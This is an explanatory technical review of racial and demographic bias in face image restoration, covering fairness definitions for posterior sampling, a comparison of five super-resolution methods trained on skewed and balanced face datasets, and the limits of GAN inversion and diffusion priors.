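If a third of the animals that could match a given blurred image are cats, the method must return a cat for that image a third of the time. A method that always returns the same answer for the same image can't do this unless the image is clear enough to show whether the animal is a cat.

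Symmetric pairwise error requires mistakes between two groups to be equally common in both directions:

P(x̂ in A and x in B) = P(x̂ in B and x in A)

For faces, it would mean that as many Black people come back white as white people come back Black.

Conditional proportional representation guarantees symmetric errors because, given the blurred picture, the original and the reconstruction are like two independent draws with the same probabilities. A cat original with a dog reconstruction is therefore as likely as a dog original with a cat reconstruction. Symmetric errors guarantee proportional representation when everyone belongs to exactly one group, because each group gains as many members as it loses.

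### Equal success rates and correct totals

Suppose a method rebuilds 90% of cats as cats and 90% of dogs as dogs. Given 20 cats and 80 dogs, it turns two cats into dogs and eight dogs into cats. The output has 26 cats instead of 20, even though the success rate is the same for both animals.

Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group makes up more than half of the population, a method that sometimes confuses it with other groups cannot both have the same success rate for every group and keep each group's share of the faces correct. If the error rates are equal, more majority faces are rebuilt as minority faces than the reverse, so the majority's share shrinks.

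Whether success rates are equal also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a method succeeds for 90% of people in each of three groups, white, South Asian and East Asian. Some of its errors will turn South Asian faces into East Asian ones or the reverse. If the two Asian groups are merged, those errors count as successes. If they made up four in ten of the errors in each Asian group, the success rate for Asian people rises to 94%, while the rate for white people stays at 90%. The same pictures are therefore fair when judged with three groups and unfair when judged with two.

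The only way to avoid the problem in this example is never to confuse South and East Asian faces. Jalal and colleagues prove more generally that only perfect reconstruction gives equal success rates under every possible grouping.

Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, used image-editing software to make young and old, Asian and non-Asian versions of celebrity portraits, then shrank and restored them. Old Asian and old non-Asian faces had similar success rates when a reconstruction had to match both age and ethnicity, but when only ethnicity had to match, the restoration methods did better on the old non-Asian faces. The edited portraits may contain stereotypes, but the two measures still gave different results on the same pictures.

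### Why only posterior sampling works for every grouping

Conditional proportional representation does not depend on the grouping in this way. Posterior sampling satisfies it by definition, because it draws each face with the probability that it was the original. The chance of drawing a face from any group is therefore the total probability of the faces in that group.

The converse also holds. If a method meets the condition for every possible group of faces, including very small and arbitrary ones, then for each blurred picture, the probability that its output falls in any given set of faces must equal the posterior probability of that set. Two probability distributions that agree on every set are the same, so the method is posterior sampling.

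This property is attractive for race, where people disagree about the categories and datasets often have no labels. It also covers small groups that no developer thought to list. Jalal and colleagues point out that the randomness is useful in practice too, because someone who gets the wrong face can run the method again. If the right group has a posterior probability of 10%, however, getting a face from that group takes ten attempts on average.

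The guarantee requires the correct posterior, and therefore the correct prior. Jalal and colleagues met this condition by testing each generator on the mix of animals it was trained on. If they had given the 20%-cat generator 500 cats and 500 dogs at 8 by 8 pixels, the same error rates would have produced 280 cats rebuilt as dogs and 59 dogs rebuilt as cats. The users of a face restoration tool are unlikely to match FFHQ's mix, in which case neither the totals nor the errors will balance.

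Their evidence on human faces is also thinner. For pictures shrunk by a factor of 32, they counted children and adults with and without glasses, and found roughly symmetric errors. They did not count by race, which Laszkiewicz and colleagues later did. Their pictures comparing reconstructions of Obama are not a controlled test, because posterior sampling and PULSE used different generators in that comparison.

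### Whether equal numbers of errors are fair

In the 20%-cat test, posterior sampling rebuilt 70 cats as dogs and 59 dogs as cats. The counts are nearly equal, but there were only 125 cats, so 56% of cats came back as dogs, while 12% of dogs came back as cats.

If a model turns the same number of faces from each group into faces of the other, the smaller group's error rate is higher by the ratio of the groups' sizes. FFHQ has 17.25 times as many white faces as Black faces, so a posterior sampler that turned 3% of white faces Black would turn about 52% of Black faces white.

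Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The argument for posterior sampling is that it treats individuals alike, because two people with identical blurred pictures have the same chance of each possible reconstruction, and those chances follow the evidence. Yet a Black user could fairly object that their portrait is more likely to come back wrong only because the collection contains fewer people like them. Each group's share of FFHQ reflects who posted portraits on Flickr under a permissive licence, which is a poor reason for anyone's face to be reconstructed wrongly.

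Which kind of fairness matters more depends on the use. Someone restoring a family photograph cares about the chance that this face will be wrong, and correct totals across all users don't help them. A historian counting the people from each group in a restored archive needs the totals to be right, and equal error rates would make the minority look larger than it was.

Weighting the groups can equalise the error rates for the family photograph. Jalal and colleagues prove that, for any fixed division into groups, there are weights that make posterior sampling equally successful for every group. With two groups, each weight is one half. With more than two, the weights depend on how easily the method confuses each group with the others, so equal weights may not equalise the error rates.

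The balanced generator roughly shows the effect of reweighting the groups. At 8 by 8 pixels, it got 24% of cats wrong, down from 56%, and 29% of dogs wrong, up from 12%. If the same rates held in a population of 1,000 animals with 200 cats, total errors would rise from about 206 to about 281, and the output would contain about 386 cats. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, and different groups would need different weights.

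### What the conditions leave out

All four conditions depend only on which group a reconstruction falls into. Ohayon and colleagues imagine a method that restores every cat well but returns the same dog for every dog. If it never confuses the two species, it meets all four conditions for cats and dogs. It would fail if someone also counted breeds, so requiring conditional proportional representation for every grouping rules it out. But auditors can count only a few groups, so they could easily pass such a method.

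Some researchers propose measuring, for each group, the distance between the distribution of its original pictures and the distribution of its reconstructions. They call a method fair if this distance is the same for every group. In one test, they secretly altered the inputs so that a restoration method added wrinkles to one ethnic group's faces. The success rates by ethnicity did not reveal the change, but the distances did.

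Making this measure equal across groups also conflicts with getting the totals right. Suppose the reconstructions as a whole have exactly the same distribution as the originals, which posterior sampling achieves in theory. Ohayon and colleagues prove that if one group has a majority and any group's reconstructions are imperfect, the groups' distances can't all be equal. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of pictures. In the 20%-cat test, the distance is at least 0.56 for cats and could be as low as 0.12 for dogs.

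Exact posterior sampling with a diffusion model also takes a great deal of computation. At each step, the sampler needs the probability of the blurred input given the current noisy picture, averaged over all the clean pictures that the noisy one could become. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) explains that estimating this average directly would mean running the generator many times per step, so practical methods approximate it.

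The approximation can lose the variety that the guarantee depends on. *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025) drew 50 reconstructions each with diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a popular method, and StableSR, a diffusion model trained specifically for restoration. The average standard deviation per pixel was 0.0453 for DPS and 0.3939 for StableSR. In *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026), DPS filled in a masked part of an FFHQ face almost identically each time.

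Neither comparison counted how many faces from each group the methods produced, and nearly identical outputs may all be correct. But if a blurred image leaves a one-in-three chance that the face is Black, and the method returns the same white face on every run, it is not sampling according to those probabilities, even if it is called "posterior sampling".

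## Five restoration methods trained on skewed and on balanced faces

Jalal and colleagues used cats and dogs to show that the training data and the restoration algorithm can both favour the majority. Laszkiewicz and colleagues ran a similar test on human faces and broke down the results by race. They trained five restoration methods twice, once on mostly white faces and once on a roughly balanced collection, then tested every version on the same shrunken portraits.

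### The two training sets

The balanced collection was FairFace's training set of about 87,000 pictures. The skewed one, UnfairFace, is a selection of about 20,000 FairFace pictures that copies CelebA's estimated racial mix:

| Category | UnfairFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 19% |
| Black | 6% | 14% |
| East Asian | 5% | 14% |
| Latino | 3% | 15% |
| Indian | 2% | 14% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 11% |
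| Southeast Asian | 0.05% | 12% |

Both sets hold about 16,500 white faces, so almost all of the roughly 67,000 pictures that FairFace adds to UnfairFace are of people who aren't white. The number of Black faces rises about tenfold, from roughly 1,200 to 12,000, while their share little more than doubles. If a method improves, the cause could be the better balance or the larger number of minority faces. The study has no balanced set of 20,000 pictures, which would have helped to separate the two.

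The test used 1,400 portraits, 200 from each category. Laszkiewicz and colleagues shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and had each method enlarge them to 128 by 128, so each input pixel corresponds to 64 output pixels.

### How the methods work

PULSE searches a generator's latent space for a matching face. The generator here was a StyleGAN2 trained on either UnfairFace or FairFace. The two versions had similar FIDs, 5.89 and 5.61 respectively, so the smaller set did not noticeably harm overall image quality.

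pSp, short for pixel2style2pixel, replaces the search with an encoder, a network that turns the small picture directly into a latent code. The encoder learns by rebuilding shrunken training photographs and comparing the results with the originals. pSp used the same two generators as PULSE, so the methods differ only in how they choose the code.

fair-pSp changes the encoder's training in three ways. Stratified sampling evens out how often the encoder trains on each group. Contrastive learning pulls together the codes of faces with the same race label and pushes the others apart. A race-label loss adds a penalty when a classifier puts the reconstruction in the wrong group. Tanjim and colleagues had designed the method for two-way attributes and released no official code, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues wrote their own version, leaving out one component that gave bad results.

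The version of posterior sampling in this test works on pixels instead of latent codes. At each step it follows

slope of log p(face | small picture) = slope of log p(small picture | face) + slope of log p(face)

and adds random noise. The first term on the right pulls the face towards the input. The second comes from a network trained on UnfairFace or FairFace, and it is the only part that depends on the training data.

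DDRM (denoising diffusion restoration models) aims at the same posterior but takes only about 20 steps. In each colour channel, a 128-by-128 picture has 16,384 numbers, and the 16-by-16 input fixes only 256 combinations of them. DDRM separates those combinations from the rest, keeps them close to the input, and uses a diffusion model to fill in the other 16,128. This works only with an exact description of how the picture lost its detail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement-Constrained Sampling for Text-Prompted Blind Face Restoration* that this requirement is hard to meet with real photographs.

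### Error rates

Race reconstruction error is the share of reconstructions that a classifier puts in a different racial category from the original. Choosing one of the seven categories at random would give an error of 0.86.

| Method | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| pSp | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| fair-pSp | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.33 | 0.31 |
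| DDRM | 0.68 | 0.36 |

DDRM improved most. Posterior sampling improved by only two points, which is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a true improvement of up to about five points.

After training on UnfairFace, all five methods restored white faces fairly well. They did worst on Southeast Asian and Indian faces, both among the rarest in that set. They often gave Black faces much lighter skin. They also failed to restore bindis and headscarves, and headscarves were still blurry when the methods were trained on FairFace.

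Ordinary measures of accuracy miss most of this. One such measure, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, and lower is better. For pSp, LPIPS improved only from 0.18 to 0.16, while the race error fell by a third. A developer who checked only LPIPS would see little reason to change the training data.

### Scoring the imbalance between groups

An average error doesn't show how unevenly a method treats the groups. To measure that, Laszkiewicz and colleagues divide each group's success rate by the sum of all seven success rates. If every group does equally well, each of these shares, s, is 1/7. Two divergence scores measure the distance from that ideal:

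χ² score = 7 × sum over groups of (s − 1/7)²

largest gap = the largest |s − 1/7|

They calculate the same two scores for the make-up of the output, where s is the fraction of reconstructions in each group. The target is again 1/7 because the test set has equal numbers from each group.

Each kind of score can miss failures that the other detects. Suppose a method succeeds for half the faces in every group, but restores every failed face from the other six groups as white. The success rates are equal, so the first χ² score is zero, but half of the output is white. With three groups, another method might restore every white face correctly but turn all Black faces Asian and all Asian faces Black. The output would have the correct total for each group, even though every Black and Asian face was restored as the wrong group.

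The χ² scores were:

| Method | Success rates: UnfairFace | Success rates: FairFace | Output shares: UnfairFace | Output shares: FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| pSp | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| fair-pSp | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| DDRM | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 0.04 |

These numbers are hard to picture, but the largest gap can be turned back into approximate success rates. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace it was 0.27, so the best-treated group, white faces, had about 41% of the summed success rates. The sum was 7 × 0.32 = 2.24, which means that about 92% of white faces stayed white. In the other six groups, an average of only 22% of faces stayed in their own group. The same calculation gives 74% and 28% for PULSE, and 90% and 36% for pSp. (The paper's formula has the error rate in one place where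 the success rate belongs, but error rates could not produce a gap as large as 0.27.)

The largest gap in DDRM's output shares was 0.41. If the group with that gap was white, white faces made up about 55% of the output instead of 14%, and roughly half of the other faces came out white.

No method passed a statistical test for equal success rates or equal output shares, even after training on FairFace. But the test is strict. With 1,400 pictures, any output-share score above about 0.009 fails, so DDRM failed with 0.04 although its output was fairly even.

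The classifier's mistakes also make it harder to rank the better methods precisely. Four of the methods trained on FairFace had error rates between 30% and 37%, and some of these errors are probably good reconstructions that the classifier mislabelled.

### Faces rebuilt from 16 pixels

In another test, Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave the methods inputs with almost no information about race. They averaged all the test portraits in each category and shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels. Each method then produced 100 faces from each of the seven resulting inputs.

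After training on UnfairFace, PULSE produced about 97% white faces, DDRM 94% and posterior sampling 71%, going by the published gaps. If the inputs contained no information, correct posterior sampling would return white faces 82% of the time, as in the training set. The correct figure should be somewhat lower, because the inputs probably still differ in average skin colour and six of the seven come from groups that aren't white. PULSE and DDRM therefore amplified the white majority. DDRM is meant to sample from the posterior, so either its shortcut or its diffusion model must have distorted the shares.

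When trained on FairFace, DDRM and posterior sampling produced nearly equal shares of each group, except that they made too few Black faces. PULSE produced no faces labelled White, although about one in five faces in FairFace is white. Nearly all of PULSE's faces were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino, and one of those groups accounted for about 63%. The classifier may label the generator's average face Southeast Asian or Latino, and PULSE may produce faces close to that average when the input rules out very little, but nobody has tested this.

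pSp and fair-pSp always return the same face for the same input, so a version for them added random noise to the 4-by-4 pictures. For pSp, the largest group's share rose from about 57% with UnfairFace to 69% with FairFace, so balanced data made its output less varied here. fair-pSp did better with both sets. Laszkiewicz and colleagues don't yet recommend this procedure, because the result could depend on how much noise one adds.

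### What the data and the algorithm each contribute

When trained on UnfairFace, posterior sampling had an error 35 points lower than DDRM's. Training DDRM on FairFace instead of UnfairFace lowered its error by 32 points. The choice of method therefore mattered about as much as the choice of data, although these two methods also use different networks.

PULSE and pSp are a cleaner comparison because they share a generator. With FairFace, PULSE got 59% of faces wrong and pSp got 37% wrong. The 22-point gap comes from the difference in how they find the latent code.

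These results bear on the argument between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru that began with PULSE. LeCun's prediction that different data would favour a different group holds up well, since PULSE stopped producing white faces from the 4-by-4 inputs after training on FairFace. But at 16 by 16 pixels, balanced data lowered PULSE's error by only six points. The data largely determine which groups PULSE's errors favour, while its search method keeps the number of errors high.

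The reason posterior sampling was so stable is less clear. Its guarantee doesn't apply here, because UnfairFace's mix is very different from the test set's. It may rely more on the input and less on the prior. Its reconstructions had the worst LPIPS of any method, 0.27 and 0.29, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues describe them as blurry. But they scored as sharper than those of pSp, fair-pSp and DDRM on the team's own sharpness measure, perhaps because leftover noise counts as fine detail.

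### Crop, camera and resolution

All these results come from small images. The models were retrained for the test because models trained on FFHQ or CelebA performed poorly on FairFace's crops and camera angles. Retraining made it possible to compare groups, but it made the results less like everyday use, where restoration tools are usually trained on tightly aligned faces, often at much higher resolution. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also took most of their settings from the original papers, and those settings may suit some methods better than others on FairFace. The comparison between training sets is therefore more reliable than the exact ranking of methods, and the error rates don't carry over to restoration apps.

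### Newer tests

Little work since then has measured face restoration separately by race. The closest recent experiment concerns compression, where an encoder reduces a portrait to very few bits and a decoder rebuilds it. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine compression models on CelebA and on two racially balanced collections, FairFace and FaceARG. At the lowest rates, a 64-by-64-pixel portrait took up about ten bytes. African faces were lighter after decoding, although standard measures of pixel error were nearly the same for every group.

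Balanced data helped less than it had in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' test. Training on FaceARG reduced the bias at medium compression, but training on FairFace did not, and sometimes increased it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that FairFace's varied poses and uneven mix of features within each race may be partly responsible. A model they trained only on African faces still made some of them lighter. A model trained only on people with the darkest skin type reproduced that skin type better. Equal numbers of each race are therefore not enough if most of the faces within a group have lighter skin.

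They also found that blurring real photographs, without compressing them, made their classifier label the darkest skin as a much lighter type. More than 30% of African faces changed category, compared with at most 6% in the other groups. People labelling the compressed portraits also saw lighter skin, so compression did lighten it, but by less than the classifier measured. If the FairFace race classifier has a similar weakness, Laszkiewicz and colleagues' test overstates how often blurry methods change Black faces. That weakness could also explain some of the missing Black faces in the 4-by-4 test.

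Ohayon and colleagues tested eleven restoration methods, including DDRM and the popular GFPGAN and CodeFormer, on their edited celebrity portraits. Young non-Asian faces fared best overall. The researchers expected this because collections such as FFHQ contain mostly young and white faces. The test had no separate category for Black faces.

Two other papers report large improvements from methods designed to preserve ethnicity. Azzopardi, Greco and Vento (2025), in *FaiResGAN*, report that their restorer preserves ethnicity, gender and age better than existing ones on FairFace and two other collections. *Addressing Racial Bias in AI-Driven Photo Restoration* reports that common models altered African features in 72% of 500 damaged photographs, and that extra training on 5,000 pictures of African people reduced this to 18%. Its FIDs of 0.42 and 0.21 are far below those of good face generators,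 which casts some doubt on its measurements.

The field's main contests don't fill the gap. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration* describes a contest that scored entries on image quality and used face-recognition software to check that each person was still recognisable. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) found that, on low-resolution pictures, recognition software mistook two different people for the same person most often when they were African. If the contest's software has the same weakness, it would more often accept a restored Black face that looks like somebody else.

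## When a real face lies outside what the generator can produce

Photo editing usually starts from a sharp portrait, which leaves far less to guess than a 16-by-16 picture does, but the person can still come out changed. To make someone look older with a GAN, an editor first needs a latent code that produces that person's face. Inversion means finding the latent code whose generated image best matches a given photograph:

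inverted code = the z with the smallest ‖x − G(z)‖

Here x is the photograph, G(z) is the face the generator makes from code z, and the bars stand for the distance between the two pictures. PULSE minimises a similar distance, but it shrinks the generated face before comparing, so many different faces can match. With a sharp photograph, every detail has to match, and usually none of the generator's faces matches exactly.

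### The error that no code removes

StyleGAN's code has 512 numbers and the portrait has 3.1 million. The faces it can make therefore form a sheet of at most 512 dimensions in the space of all pictures, and most photographs lie off it. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) points out that the best any search can then do is return the nearest picture on the sheet. The distance from the photograph to that picture is the range error. If the sheet is nearly flat at that point, Pythagoras' theorem gives

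(total error)² = (range error)² + (search error)²

where the search error is the distance between the face the search found and the best one available. With a range error of 3 and a search error of 4, the total is 5. A perfect search would bring it down to 3 but no lower.

Some inversion methods adjust the code step by step for each photograph. Others train an encoder that produces a code in one pass, which is faster. Some combine the two, starting with the encoder's code and then adjusting it step by step. None of these methods can remove the range error if the generator stays fixed.

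Which picture is nearest to the real face depends on how distance is measured. *Encoding in Style* (2020), which introduced the pSp encoder, compared two versions of it on celebrity portraits. One was trained with an extra penalty for outputs that face-recognition software scored as unlike the original person. Both versions had a mean squared pixel error of 0.03 and an LPIPS (a measure of perceptual difference) of 0.17, but similarity to the original person was 0.56 with the penalty and 0.19 without it, where 1 is a perfect match. A low pixel error therefore doesn't guarantee that the face still looks like the same person.

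### More numbers in the code, worse edits

The second code that StyleGAN computes before it draws a face also has 512 numbers, and the space of these codes is called W. Giving each of the generator's 18 layers its own code, instead of one shared code, produces a larger space called W+, with 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. W+ contains everything in W and much more, so it allows closer copies of unusual faces. The revised *PULSE* paper also mentions reports of more diverse faces in an enlarged StyleGAN latent space.

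Editing works by moving the code in a chosen direction:

edited code = inverted code + strength × direction

Moving a code in one direction might make a face older, and moving it in another might add glasses. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* that a larger code space gives more accurate copies but weakens the link between the code and the features the generator has learned. A likely reason is that the generator makes each face from only one or two codes during training, so the discriminator never scores pictures made from 18 unrelated codes. A direction that ages ordinary faces may distort one of these pictures or change another feature.

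Someone whose face is unlike most of the training faces may therefore have to choose between an accurate likeness and one that can be edited well.

In-domain inversion, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, stays in W and keeps codes in the region the generator learned. Many earlier encoders trained only on generated faces, for which the correct code is known, and so never received a real photograph. The new encoder trains on real ones. The fixed generator turns each of its codes back into a picture, and training compares that picture with the original while a discriminator checks that it looks real. For each new photograph, a search then refines the encoder's code by minimising

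‖x − G(z)‖ + λ₁ ‖F(x) − F(G(z))‖ + λ₂ ‖z − E(G(z))‖

F is a network that extracts visual features, E is the encoder, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. To compute the last term, the method generates the face for the current code, encodes that face and measures how far the new code is from the current one. The encoder has learned to produce codes in the familiar region, so a code outside that region tends to change in this process, and the penalty pulls it inwards.

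In a generator trained on FFHQ, the familiar region consists mostly of white faces, so this pull toward it may make other people's faces lose more of their likeness. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. *Encoding in Style* found that IDInvert, an earlier version of the method, kept general attributes fairly well but lost identity and fine detail.

The e4e encoder is a compromise that lets the layers' codes differ only a little and keeps each one close to W, according to *Deep Generative Views to Mitigate Gender Classification Bias Across Gender-Race Groups* (2022). *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), which introduced e4e, reports that pSp copies photographs slightly more accurately but that faces edited with e4e look much better.

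### Changing the generator for one photograph

*Near Perfect GAN Inversion* changes the generator instead. It argues that methods with a fixed generator cannot accurately reproduce faces from groups under-represented in the training set. Its algorithm, Clone, first uses ordinary inversion to find the code for the nearest face the generator can produce. It then holds that code fixed and adjusts the generator until the code produces the photograph.

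Two losses guide the adjustment. The local loss compares the generated picture with the photograph at several levels of detail and adds a penalty if the discriminator rates the picture as fake. The global loss is the generator's original training loss, computed on its training pictures, and keeps the generator's other faces from changing. For portraits, the local loss applies in about a quarter of the steps. The process takes up to 100,000 steps for one photograph and requires the discriminator and the training set as well as the generator.

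The paper shows near-identical copies of people with hairstyles, facial tattoos and cultural jewellery that the training set lacked, and standard editing directions still work on the copies. These examples are good evidence that Clone can reach faces outside the original range, but they don't show how often faces from a whole group lie outside it. FFHQ has at least 2,000 Black faces, so an ordinary portrait of a Black person is much less likely to be out of range than a portrait of someone with a facial tattoo. The paper's scores for human faces come from CelebA-HQ, whose faces are mostly white.

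A near-perfect copy also adds very little information about anyone else in the group. If an editor makes the copied face older, the edit still relies on how the original training faces aged.

### Whether inversion preserves race

Some researchers use inversion to build fairer face datasets, and errors that differ by race would undermine that work. In *Toward responsible face datasets*, Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023) inverted labelled photographs from the MORPH collection, using pSp and a StyleGAN3 generator trained on FFHQ. They fitted a statistical model to each group's codes and drew new codes from it, so they could generate as many new faces of that group as they wanted. They couldn't use methods like Clone, which give each photograph its own generator, because the codes would no longer share one space.

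The researchers' "key assumption" is that inversion leaves a person's demographics unchanged, and they checked it by looking at examples. Another of their tests provides indirect evidence. They generated 1,000 faces from each of the White, Black and Latino models, and the FairFace classifier assigned most of them to the intended group. If inversion had turned most Black faces white, the codes labelled "Black" would have produced white faces, and the classifier's results would have shown the mismatch.

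The test could still miss changes, such as lighter skin or altered features, that leave the race label the same. It also left out Asian faces because MORPH had too few, and the assumption is most doubtful for rare groups.

*Deep Generative Views to Mitigate Gender Classification Bias Across Gender-Race Groups* also inverts photographs, using e4e, and then makes variants of them with the aim of making gender classifiers fairer across races. A face detector removes variants that no longer show a face, but it would keep one whose apparent race had changed.

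Measurements of inversion error by race are hard to find. The errors that Laszkiewicz and colleagues reported for pSp come from 16-by-16 inputs, so they combine errors from the generator's limited range with errors from guessing missing detail. A proper test would invert equal numbers of sharp photographs from each group and compare likeness, skin tone and race labels. Pixel error alone would mislead because the same proportional change produces a smaller error on darker skin. If inversion makes skin 10% too bright, a pixel at brightness 200 is off by 20 and a pixel at 80 is off by 8, so the squared error for the darker skin is about one-sixth as large.

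### A bedroom model that restores faces

The 512-number limit doesn't apply to diffusion models, because their starting noise has as many numbers as the picture they generate. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on images unlike its training data. They hid 70% of a portrait's pixels at random, added noise to the rest, and restored the face with a model trained only on bedrooms.

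The method resembles PULSE. It searches for starting noise that produces a picture which, after the same damage, matches the damaged portrait. The model turns noise into a picture in only three steps, which makes the search practical but gives crude pictures when there is no input to match. Early in the search, the result has the straight edges and boxy shapes of a bedroom, which gradually turn into a face.

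The table gives the accuracy for 100 celebrity portraits in decibels of PSNR, where higher is better and one decibel less means about 26% more squared error:

| Model trained on | 70% of pixels hidden | Enlarged four times |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 33.78 | 31.27 |
| Bedrooms | 32.76 | 30.34 |
| Churches | 32.62 | 30.10 |

Training on bedrooms instead of faces lowered the score by about one decibel. The restoration method had a larger effect. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), using a face model and 1,000 steps, scored 31.98 and 26.82 in the two tests, lower than the bedroom model in both.

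Jia and colleagues explain this partly by Bayes' rule. They treat the prior as a list of M candidate pictures with different probabilities, and prove that

chance of settling on the wrong candidate ≤ C × M × e^(−δm)

C limits how much more probable one candidate can be than another before the input is considered. There are m measured values, and δ is how strongly each one, on average, favours the best match over the runner-up. As m grows, the posterior concentrates on the best match and the prior probabilities stop mattering.

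The effect on a rare group can be large. Suppose the prior makes a white face 17.25 times as probable as the Black face in the photograph, as in FFHQ, and each measured value favours the true face by a factor of e^0.001. A 16-by-16 colour picture has 768 values, which together favour the true face by a factor of e^0.768, or about 2.2, so the white face remains eight times as probable. A 256-by-256 portrait with 70% of its pixels hidden still has about 59,000 values, which favour the true face by a factor of e^59, far more than any realistic imbalance in the training data.

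To check that the best match usually stands out, Jia and colleagues compared each damaged portrait with every picture in the collection. The runner-up, a different photograph, had a mean squared error on average 0.22 higher than the best match's, on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. But a version of the same portrait with skin lighter by 0.05 over a third of the picture would differ from the original by a mean squared error of only 0.0008, about 260 times less. Ruling out that version takes many more measured values or much less noise.

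The proof also assumes that the true picture is close to one of the candidates, which seems unlikely when a bedroom model is reconstructing a face. Jia and colleagues' other explanation fits that case better. It is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other in much the same way in most photographs. For pixels eight apart, the correlation was 0.76 in the bedroom model's pictures and 0.78 in the face model's. A model can therefore fill the small gaps between visible pixels scattered all over a portrait without having learned what a face looks like.

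One large gap is much harder to fill than scattered missing pixels. Jia and colleagues hid a square with sides 60% as long as the picture's, which removed only 36% of the pixels, about half as many as in the scattered test. Yet when they used a face model to restore a picture of a church, it filled the square with something like a face. Sunglasses or a hand in front of a portrait leave a similar gap, and a model trained mostly on white faces may fill it with features typical of white people.

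### Human-face models tested on animals

Animal faces provide another test of mismatched training data. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, used a diffusion model trained on FFHQ to remove blur from pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They compared DPS with their own sampler, PDPS, which replaces one of DPS's approximations with an average over many random draws. Total variation, the third method, uses no training pictures and simply prefers smooth areas with few edges. The PSNR scores were:

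| Method | Motion blur: humans | Motion blur: animals | Nonlinear blur: humans | Nonlinear blur: animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 24.94 | 23.95 | 18.66 | 18.81 |
| DPS | 26.83 | 23.82 | 20.96 | 17.17 |
| PDPS | 28.86 | 25.45 | 28.44 | 24.45 |

Total variation uses no training data, so it serves as a control for how hard the animal pictures are without a learned prior. It lost one decibel on motion blur and nothing on nonlinear blur, while the methods that use the face model lost between 3.0 and 4.0 decibels, so most of their loss comes from the mismatch between the model and the pictures. On nonlinear blur, DPS with the human-face model did worse on animals than total variation did.

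Chang and colleagues present PDPS as robust to mismatch. It stayed ahead of the other methods, but it lost slightly more decibels than DPS in both tests, so its lead comes from its better starting point. Their theory also gives a reason to expect losses, because mistakes in the learned score add more to their error bound when the input and the prior disagree.

In *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a model trained on cats to dogs and wild animals. When they enlarged small pictures of dogs, their method had an LPIPS of 0.183, compared with 0.260 for an existing method, FLOWER (lower is better). They conclude that FLOWER commits too strongly to the mismatched prior, but the LPIPS scores don't support that explanation. On cats, where there is no mismatch, the scores were already 0.141 and 0.256, so FLOWER hardly got worse on dogs. On wild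 animals, both methods' scores worsened by about 0.05.

They also generated several reconstructions of each picture and measured how much each pixel varied between them. Errors tended to be largest where the reconstructions differed most, even on dogs and wild animals. A restoration tool could use this variation to mark the parts of a portrait that the input leaves uncertain.

All of this is indirect evidence about human groups. A dog differs from a cat or a person far more than people of different races differ from each other, and FFHQ includes some faces from many groups but no animals. The losses for a rare human group are therefore probably smaller in decibels, but they may matter more, because a slight change to the eyes or skin tone can make someone look like another person while barely affecting the PSNR.

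### Details the input does not record

A restored face can match the input perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a tool shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of four pixels. A block with brightnesses 100, 100, 100 and 100 has the same average as one with 80, 120, 80 and 120. Smooth hair and tightly curled hair could therefore produce the same small picture, and you couldn't tell which was in the original by comparing the restored face with that picture.

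Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, show that the same limit applies to checking the prior. They build a family of priors that differ from the original by a strength a, from 0 for no change to 1 for the largest change considered, and ask which strength the measurement y supports:

p(a | y) ∝ p(y | a) × p(a)

If the change affects only details that the measurement doesn't record, p(y | a) is the same for every a, so the measurement gives no information about whether the original prior was wrong.

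The main example is the black hole in the galaxy M87, where the prior comes from physics simulations. The telescope data are clearly sensitive to an extra bright spot beside the ring. On two of the four observing days, they supported a stronger spot than did about 97% of simulated observations without one. The data are poorly sensitive to the ring's shape. Even simulated black holes from the original prior often appeared stretched, so the test could not establish whether the real ring is stretched.

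Testing the wrong kind of change to the prior can also leave the true image less probable than before, even under the best-supported prior, as in a case Wang and Bouman give. In portraits, dark pixels may come from dark skin or dim light. If a developer lets the prior vary only in lighting, the input may appear to support a dimly lit white face.

The less the input constrains the face, the more the reconstruction depends on the training data, and the harder it is to detect an error from the input alone. Generating more reconstructions from the same prior won't necessarily expose the error, because they may all share it. A second photograph of the same person could expose it if that photograph records details the first one lost.

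## Unrequested changes of skin tone and race in current image systems

Many people now edit portraits by typing an instruction, such as "make this person look like a chief executive". One part of the editor turns the instruction into numbers, another compresses the photograph, and a diffusion model uses both at every step as it turns noise into a new picture. Qwen-Image-Edit processes the photograph twice, using a vision-language model to capture its content and an encoder to capture its appearance.

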